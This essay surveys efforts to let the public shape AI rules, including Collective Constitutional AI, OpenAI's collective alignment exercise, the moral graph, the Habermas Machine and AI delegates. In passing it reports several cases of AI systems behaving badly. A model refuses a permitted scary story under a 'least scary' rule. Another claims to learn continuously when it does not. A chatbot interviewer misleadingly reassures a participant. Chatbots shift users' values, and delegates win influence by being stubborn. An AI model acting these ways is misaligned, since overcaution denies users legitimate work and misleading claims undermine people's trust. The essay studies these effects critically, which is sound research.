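People who rate answers one at a time can reward flattery, even if they would reject a general rule that chatbots should flatter users. Two AI companies have therefore consulted the public about the rules themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. In 2025, OpenAI asked roughly a thousand people around the world to judge chatbot answers, and used their judgments to revise its rules.

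Anthropic could train a model on the public's rules because it already used a method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, or constitution. A model then picks which of two answers better fits these principles, and its choices replace human raters' choices in training.

### A thousand Americans and 1,127 statements

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the first experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers couldn't balance the sample by race with the company's tools. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. This left out people who knew little about AI, even though it may affect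 them too.

The participants used Polis, an online platform for consulting large numbers of people. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They couldn't discuss the statements with one another. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers started with 21 "seed" statements of their own, because people in pilots without examples had been confused about what to propose. Seven of these drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. As new statements came in, the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because changing a constitution can't give a model the ability to report anything. That is true, but it meant they removed a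 wish about AI because this method couldn't fulfil it.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis stores the votes in a table that records how each person voted on each statement, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains. From this table, the software places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together, and then divides them into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with it:

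score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.19 |
| Second statement | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

More people support the first statement, but the second scores much higher because the small group has as much weight as the large one. Researchers call this kind of support across groups "bridging". It is meant to stop a majority from imposing its rules on a minority.

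The protection depends on which groups the software finds. Suppose 80 out of 100 people agree with a statement. If the 20 opponents form their own group, the score is 1 × 0 = 0. If they are split evenly between two groups of 50, it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a method with guarantees for every subset of voters, whether or not anyone has identified it as a group.

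*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a different formula. It scores a statement by its support in the least favourable group, and defines groups by characteristics such as age, religion and political party. Under that rule, a statement with 83% support in each of two groups beats one with 100% in one group and 70% in the other. Multiplying the two percentages reverses the order, with scores of 0.69 and 0.70. However, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found that the two formulas gave closely matching scores in real Polis consultations. How people are sorted into groups may therefore matter more than the formula.

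### From votes to principles

The votes gave every statement a score, but Huang and colleagues still had to decide how many statements would become rules. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's standard constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they expected training to work more reliably if the two constitutions were similar in size. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to be included.

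Three researchers then merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Merging removed some differences in meaning. The researchers dropped "The AI should be fair" because they thought "The AI must be fair and impartial" covered it, although some people think fairness can require giving one side extra help. Another participant wanted an AI that would "show concern for all" and stick to facts, but the merged version mentions only sticking to facts.

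Next the researchers reworded the statements as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changes the meaning slightly, because a person can want an AI to be respectful without wanting it to be as respectful as possible. The finished constitution had 75 principles, including "Choose the response that is least scary". The model trained on it declined to write a very scary story about death, while a model trained on the standard constitution wrote one. Whoever asked for an AI that wasn't scary may not have objected to it writing scary stories.

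The participants also voted on each statement separately, as the people in the painting poll did with colours and animals. One principle favours the answer most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", and another favours the one that is "least dangerous or hateful". Nobody voted on which principle should take priority when the two conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

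### The public's model and Anthropic's

To test the public's rules, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
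|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of them. Raters therefore slightly favoured the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin that was barely statistically significant. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because of the accessibility principle.

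On opinion poll questions, the public's model matched Americans' answers less well than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. That seems consistent with the participants' request for an impartial AI rather than one that shared their views.

The model trained on the public's constitution was more forthcoming on questions of fact. Asked whether the moon landings were faked, it explained the evidence that they were real, while the standard model replied that it had no view. But when asked whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. The public's constitution included a principle favouring the answer that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". The participants presumably wanted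 an AI that really improved, but training on that principle rewards a model for appearing to improve. These examples can show how a rule goes wrong but not how often, because the researchers chose prompts likely to bring out differences. They had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

### Contested rules and vague ones

A score that requires about 85% support in both groups will exclude most of what people disagree about. The researchers marked eight of their 21 seed statements as potentially controversial. Only one of these, about conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the final constitution, compared with at least nine of the other thirteen. The potentially controversial statements that are missing include ones about free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another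 put individual liberty above collective welfare, and both failed for lack of consensus. A model trained without either statement still has to answer questions about compulsory vaccination, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training.

Some principles that did pass seem almost empty, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". Vague statements may win support because everybody can read their own meaning into them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested this on four Polis consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They counted a statement as ambiguous if raters disagreed about what it would permit in particular cases, and found that ambiguous statements had no stable tendency to win more support across groups. But the raters were language models playing members of the public, and in a separate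 test their ambiguity rankings matched people's only moderately (a correlation of 0.48). On this evidence, scoring by agreement clearly drops contested rules, but we don't know whether it favours vague ones.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process has no formal guarantees and ignores established results in social choice. It suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. Under a proportional rule, a united fifth of the voters could expect to choose about 15 of 75 principles. Under the Polis score, they can block other people's principles if the software recognises them as a group, but they can't get any of their own adopted without support from the rest. But a proportional rule has the drawback of producing a constitution with more conflicting principles.

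Defenders of public constitutions can point out that critics know all this because the researchers published it. Huang and colleagues released the votes, the code, the seed statements and their table of merged statements. Anyone who thinks the cut-off was too strict can choose another and see which rules would have passed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues similarly, about Constitutional AI in general, that people can read and debate a list of principles, whereas the choices of crowdworkers are opaque.

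### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on an exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own. They didn't read the Spec. Concrete examples reduce the risk that people agree on a word such as "truthful" while meaning different things by it. But OpenAI chose the prompts, and models wrote the answers, including three per prompt meant to represent a range of opinions.

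To find out where the participants disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI then gave it to a reasoning model, GPT‑5 Thinking, and had the model rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

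The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model may have ranked some answers highly because people tend to like them, whatever the Spec says. Having the model rank the answers again without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed rules. In the first, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec, and OpenAI kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the participants' responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each change. The researcher inferred that people would want an AI to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated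 method missed. But one researcher can't read every response if many more people take part.

### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy and product plans. It was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) describes the main decisions, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives a matching account.

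| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the party or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended this, but wanted more research and safeguards first |

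OpenAI had a good reason to hesitate over tailored political content. Someone ranking a single political message can judge whether it is fair, but not what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to every voter. The rankings therefore left out a relevant fact, as Fred's request for box A did. OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked again, but it didn't check its final proposals with them. The refusal may well be right, but there is no evidence they would have agreed with it.

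### Where somebody had to interpret

Huang and colleagues tried to limit their own influence by relying on a numerical score, and they list the subjective decisions they still had to make. Both exercises required such decisions at every stage.

| Decision | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Adults familiar with generative AI | People who could read English |
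| What they judged | Seed statements and one another's proposals | Selected prompts with four answers each |
| What to leave out | Staff removed about three quarters of the statements and merged others | Staff concentrated on widely shared preferences |
| How votes became rules | Staff set a cut-off and reworded the statements | A researcher or a model inferred rules from rankings and explanations |
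| Which rules to use | The research team decided | Internal reviewers decided |

Any of these could change the result even if the public's opinions stayed the same. Some were also avoidable. Huang and colleagues mention that they could have avoided a cut-off by keeping every statement and giving the higher-scoring ones more weight in training.

The researchers could have tested several of the other decisions at once with a second round of questions, showing participants the reworded principles and answers from the trained model and asking whether this was what they had meant. Somebody would probably have objected to the ban on ghost stories. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar, giving participants examples of model behaviour, and OpenAI says the only way to be sure about a proposed rule is to go back and ask people about it and its effects.

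A rule still needs interpreting when a model applies it, even if the public has approved its exact wording. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Eleanor Clifford and others in which different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

### What became of the rules

Anthropic never replaced its own constitution with the public's, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods of alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

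Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the January 2026 version as the company's own vision for the model and gives the reasons behind it. Carlsmith says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that he helped write the constitution as an Anthropic employee. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. Neither company seems to have held another public vote on its rules in 2026. *Living constitutions* (November 2026) proposes that citizens help revise a constitution continually, but for "sovereign" models, which countries develop for themselves.

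In 2026 Anthropic consulted outsiders in another way, through discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups (*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026). According to xskill's Russian summary, also titled *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the discussions are meant to influence Claude's constitution, the values Anthropic trains into Claude and the behaviour Anthropic tests for. Discussions let people give reasons and question one another, which the Polis participants couldn't do. But they produce no table of votes, so it is harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic has understood what people told it.

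## The moral graph: asking for the values behind an opinion

The Americans who voted on Anthropic's statements approved or rejected one sentence at a time, without giving reasons. In 2023 OpenAI funded a trial of a method that starts with people's reasons. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reported the first results, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the method in full. A chatbot interviews each person about how an AI should handle a hard case, then writes up the value behind their opinion as a "values card". Participants then judge which values are wiser, and their judgments form a network called a moral graph.

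### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion that people use when they choose and that matters to them for more than practical reasons. Suppose you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. You want one that is open and where the two of you can really talk. Both are criteria, but only the second is a value, because you care about it for more than getting dinner.

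A values card therefore lists what somebody pays attention to when choosing well. "Honesty" becomes at least three different cards, because one person attends to the limits of their evidence, another to how the listener might misunderstand them, and a third to whether the words feel true as they say them. The PRISM participants who asked for a truthful AI differed in much the same way.

### One interview about abortion

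Participants picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and another was about the weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The third came from a Christian girl considering an abortion who wanted to know what to do. GPT-4 interviewed the participants, with instructions to look for the values behind slogans. It could ask about a similar choice the participant had made, what good a rule is meant to protect, or what someone they admired would notice.

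The paper reproduces the abortion interview whose opening a language model rated most ideological. "Do what Jesus would want you to do," the participant wrote, adding that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked about a hard decision of her own, she said she had once thought she was pregnant while at college, and would have had an abortion because she was mostly concerned about herself. Her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. Looking back, she thought about how scared she had been, how others would feel, and the consequences she hadn't considered. She now looked to the Bible for guidance.

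The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", which said ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed, as long as the user was a Christian. She believed other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and she refused again. It then asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT. She said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript shows no change to the card.

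That reassurance was misleading, because the project aimed to produce one model for everybody and her card went into the shared graph. The graph can record that a value applies only in a certain context, so it could record her condition. The card also omits her concern for how others would feel and her belief that the baby has a soul, which was one of the first reasons she gave. The interview revealed things about her that an opinion poll would have missed, but the card includes few of them.

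### Judging which value is wiser

After the interview, each participant read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another. In one, the narrator relies on discipline and feels exhausted. Then a chat about astronomy leads to hours of happy reading, and the narrator decides curiosity is a better route to achievement. For each story, participants said whether the person had become wiser.

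Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value "wiser" than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context. The old value is no longer needed because the new one captures what was important about it or balances it against other concerns. Moving from curiosity to a healthy family life wouldn't count, since those values are about different things.

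If most people agree that moving from one value to another makes someone wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the first to the second. The project discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. This happened to only two of the 71 arrows that had enough votes.

To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages. Each value passes part of its score along its arrows to the values that people judged wiser. Suppose three values each have an arrow to "compassion", which has one arrow to "informed choice". Every value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its total. Compassion gets 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55 points, and informed choice gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. Informed choice wins, although a simple count of arrows would put compassion ahead by three to one.

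This is meant to help values that come from relevant experience, even if few participants start with them. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more judgments came in, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is one example, and the value came up in only 22% of those participants' interviews, so it is weak evidence that the graph identifies expertise.

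The process began with a religious prohibition, but "Religious Adherence" lost in its part of the graph to "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience.

### What 500 Americans thought of it

The sample of 500 was representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows.

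| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Completed a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The researchers also ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each, and the moral graph did better on every question they compared. People whose first answers sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else.

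The question about fairness showed participants their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same 89% as endorsing the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because a voter can think an election was fair and still prefer the candidate who lost.

The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for the chatbot despite their different views on abortion. It searched the data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but both judged a third to be wiser than their own. It found many, but we can't tell from this how often the two parties disagreed. There were also few judgments per arrow, at most 15 on average, because 500 people read three stories each and there were 100 arrows. A vote of ten to five could easily come from an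 evenly divided public, and agreement between the parties on one arrow may reflect the judgments of only a handful of people from each.

The Institute also cautions that participants' satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some of them disliked. They were judging only the process, since nobody had yet trained a model on the graph.

### Reasons, scales and roles

A ranking or a vote records what people concluded but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides.

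*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. Ambition and social pressure can produce the same ranking, but a person responding to pressure would choose differently once it was gone. The paper adds that institutions simplify people's wishes further. A social media user may want meaningful connection, which the recommendation software measures as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue.

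Sometimes people can't weigh their values against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not think either option is better, but that doesn't make the two equally good. If they were, an extra €100 a year abroad would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't. No pair of utility numbers can represent this, because one number must be larger or the two must be equal, so there are no utilities for Harsanyi's sum to add.

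Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role instead of satisfying preferences. They point out that RLHF raters often do something like this already, when a company asks them which answer is more helpful or less harmful rather than which one they personally like. A good assistant would help the emigrant understand the choice and leave the decision to them, without pretending to know which country was better for them. It would also refuse to help a user harm others.

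The people affected should negotiate these standards, and a self-driving car would need different ones from a chatbot. A majority vote isn't enough. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, for example, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the copyright holders could reasonably veto it. People who can't agree could use separate systems if this did little harm to anyone else. Otherwise, a developer could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. But nobody would actually have agreed to those norms, and the developer could predict them wrongly, as with extrapolated volition.

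This account helps explain why Republicans and Democrats could agree. They only had to decide how an assistant should talk to a girl who is considering an abortion, not whether abortion is wrong. But the participant who called abortion murder would say that the unborn child is also affected and has no part in the negotiation. She could object that an assistant takes a side when it leaves the decision to the girl's conscience.

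### The chatbot's influence

The interviewer may supply some of the values it records. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to distinguish what people would have reported on their own from what they accepted at the AI's suggestion. They make this point about methods that collect values as free text, but it applies to the moral graph too. In the abortion interview, the chatbot restated the participant's values in its own words after almost every answer.

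Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether chatbots can shift people's values even when instructed not to recommend a decision or advocate any value. They had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-written text. Afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot prioritized personal interests over social ones more than the readers did, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict whose priorities shifted.

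The experiment didn't test the moral graph's interviewer, which asks people about their past choices and might keep them closer to their settled values. But participants in the moral graph trial approved their cards right after talking to a chatbot, when an effect like this would be strongest.

Their approval is also weak evidence that the cards were accurate. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month and then examined an AI's account of their values. Afterward, thirteen were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the AI was only moderately accurate at predicting the participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire. It tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. The change from "Religious Adherence" to personal conscience goes in the same direction. We can't tell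 from one case whether GPT-4 caused the change, because Americans may simply prefer conscience to obedience.

The moral graph project also merged cards that seemed to express the same value, and 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well. They may share those values, or they may accept most sympathetic descriptions of themselves, the way many of Wu's participants defended answers they had rejected. The researchers could test this by changing one important line on some people's cards and counting how many object.

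The stories have a similar weakness, because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. It could as easily write about a man who follows his curiosity from hobby to hobby, finishes nothing, and is much happier once he learns discipline. If most readers approved of both stories, the arrow's direction would depend on which one they read.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories make the method susceptible to bias in the model, and suggest replacing them with participants' own accounts of how their values changed. They also argue that slogans and social pressure can't easily plant a value, because people know what to attend to only if they have lived by that value. Anyone can also trace a winning value back to the interviews behind it. This last defence is a good one, because the published transcript lets readers see where the "Religious Adherence" card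 went wrong.

### Broad agreement and real conflicts

One criterion from the trial was whether ChatGPT could help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Republicans and Democrats could both support that, but one side might have a priest in mind and the other a doctor. The disagreement will return when the model has to suggest someone.

The paper replies that many conflicts disappear once people get past slogans or notice that their values apply in different contexts. It adds that the arrows are meant to lead to values that cover more of what matters, not to vaguer ones. The cards are more specific than the public constitution's request for the response with "the most good qualities", but two people can both attend carefully to the girl's wellbeing and give her opposite advice.

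The obvious test is to train a model on the cards and ask people from both parties to judge its answers. The 2024 paper left this for later, and the people who wrote it didn't yet know whether users would prefer such a model. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant that went towards fine-tuning an open model. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the 2024 paper, still listed as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide AI agents as users would want. They described such structured models of value in general as "still mostly theoretical".

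Each arrow is the result of a vote, and PageRank adds up the results, even though Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't want to aggregate values. They object that averages and majorities favour "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Using PageRank this way also assumes that people who think B wiser than A would accept C on the word of others who think C wiser than B. Majority votes can contradict that by forming a circle, as they did with the office snacks. The trial produced one small circle, and the researchers ignored its arrows.

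They reply that the votes they collect contain more information than ordinary ones, because people vote on a particular context after reading a reason for the change. They think this might avoid some of the impossibility results in social choice theory, but they haven't proved it. They also accept that no wiser value will settle disputes about who wins and who loses. For those, they suggest separate models for different people, or a vote.

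## AI mediators and AI delegates

The moral graph's chatbot recorded people's values, and the participants judged which were wiser. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a system that drafts a joint position for a group and predicts how each member would vote on it. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of public reasoning. In newer systems, AI delegates argue on behalf of people who aren't present.

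### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had groups of about five people consider questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to one another. Each question took about fifteen minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion with reasons, on average 65 words long.
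2. A language model read the opinions and drafted sixteen statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the sixteen.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner.
5. The system repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants ranked these themselves, and the same voting rule picked one.
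6. Each person privately criticised that statement. The models used the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the participants also ranked.
7. The participants chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The second model is a reward model, which the researchers fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, as companies do in RLHF. But it also takes the person's opinion as input, so it can give the same statement a high score for Dina and a low one for Emil.

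The voting rule, called the Schulze method, picks the statement that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the method in effect ignores the narrowest of those majorities. Adding near-copies of a statement doesn't split its support.

| Step | Interpretation or aggregation |
|---|---|
| Drafting statements | Interpretation of what could unite the opinions |
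| Predicting rankings | Interpretation of each person separately |
| Combining predicted rankings | Aggregation of the model's predictions |
| Combining people's own rankings | Aggregation of stated preferences |
| Revising after criticism | Interpretation of the criticisms, then aggregation again |

The system therefore holds an election using predicted votes that nobody has cast. If the reward model gets Emil's opinion wrong, the voting rule will count the wrong prediction as his vote. Emil can object when he ranks the statements himself, but he sees only those that won the simulated election. A statement he would have preferred may already have lost.

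### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the criticism stage.

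In the three main experiments, participants preferred statements revised in response to their criticisms over the originals 64% to 68% of the time. A further experiment ruled out the explanation that people simply like whatever they have worked on longer. In it, everyone wrote criticisms, but only some of the new statements took them into account, and participants ranked those higher.

People's views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, as if one person had joined the majority in one of every five groups split three to two. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's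 opinions. But it rose by a similar amount when the group had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI.

To measure how much each statement reflected the minority's opinions, the researchers used software to place every text on a line from disagreement to agreement. If the majority's opinions average 1 on this line and the minority's average 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. They had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so their criticisms gained them more than a proportional share. This only measures which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could give the minority enough weight and still leave out its main reason. Although the revisions moved the text towards the minority, majorities grew in 29%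 to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while minorities grew in 20% to 26%.

In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 nationally representative people, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-checking, so these shifts may not have brought people closer to an informed preference.

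### Objections to a machine that seeks agreement

According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas told the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that Google was apparently using his name for promotion and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind replied that it had "no intention" of using his name for any future project or service.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, says the machine departs from Habermas's theory by always producing a joint statement. Habermas thinks people in a discussion must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their views, but they may still end up disagreeing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar objection to Alessandro Volpe. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the designers built the system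 to bring people together and then treated convergence as evidence that it had worked.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They say common ground can include a clear account of disagreement, such as a statement that the group accepts one point but is divided on another, which people could then use as the agenda for their next discussion. The machine can write such statements, but the researchers trained it to win endorsement, so it would learn to record a split only if participants happened to like seeing one recorded.

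Palomo Hernández also complains that participants work in isolation, only writing opinions and rating statements. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the experiments didn't measure whether people came to trust or respect one another. He worries that people who see a machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy of meeting in person. But private mediation also protects people from the pressure to conform that worried Coca-Cola's researchers, and could include many who would never get a seat at a meeting. The loss seems more serious for a school board, whose members have to go on working together, than for a national consultation.

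Spang and Coeckelbergh's letter, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, points out that the machine gives everyone an equal vote however much they have at stake, which is the same problem as in the example of the college chatbot and the Pell Grant. According to the 2026 paper, organisers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, but there are reasons to be wary of weighing strength of feeling, one being that people could exaggerate it.

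### Sending a delegate instead

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write, rank and criticise. In Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, an AI delegate does most of this work. The experiment asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between four priorities for AI policy. On privacy, for example, one priority was limiting government surveillance and another was paying people for their data. Each participant tried three methods in random order:

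- **Direct discussion.** The participant debated with four AI agents playing other people, while another model drafted the budget.
- **A delegate.** An AI agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- **A single model.** One model interviewed the participant, combined this with four mock interviews, and wrote the budget by itself.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single model. The next table shows, in standard deviations, how far direct discussion and the delegate each outperformed the single model, and how much of the gap between the single model and direct discussion the delegate closed. The last two percentages are calculated from the published differences.

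| Measure | Delegate's lead | Direct discussion's lead | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The 68% that Anthis and colleagues emphasise is therefore the highest of three satisfaction results. Participating "directly" also meant arguing with four bots, which one person found hard to keep up with. When the researchers asked participants to compare a delegate with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried, opinions split evenly.

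Participants generally thought that their delegates had represented them accurately. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the satisfaction gap, so making delegates more accurate might not close it. Some people may want to speak for themselves even when a delegate represents them well. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". People who took part directly also changed their own budgets slightly more than those with delegates did (15.4 percentage points versus 13.9).

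### Wordy and stubborn delegates

Before involving real people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates between AI delegates representing simulated people, with randomly varied instructions. They measured a delegate's influence by how closely the group's final budget matched the one its simulated person wanted. If Dina wants to split the money 40–30–20–10 and the group splits it equally, the four differences add up to 40 percentage points. The match is 100% minus half of that, or 80%.

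Delegates had more influence if they spoke later, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the person's preferred figures. The effect sizes below come from a repeat of the experiment that used only Google's Gemini models. The figures for length and cooperation apply the average effect across the whole range the researchers tested.

| Difference | Gain in match, percentage points |
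|---|---|
| Having a delegate in the debate at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating preferred figures | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

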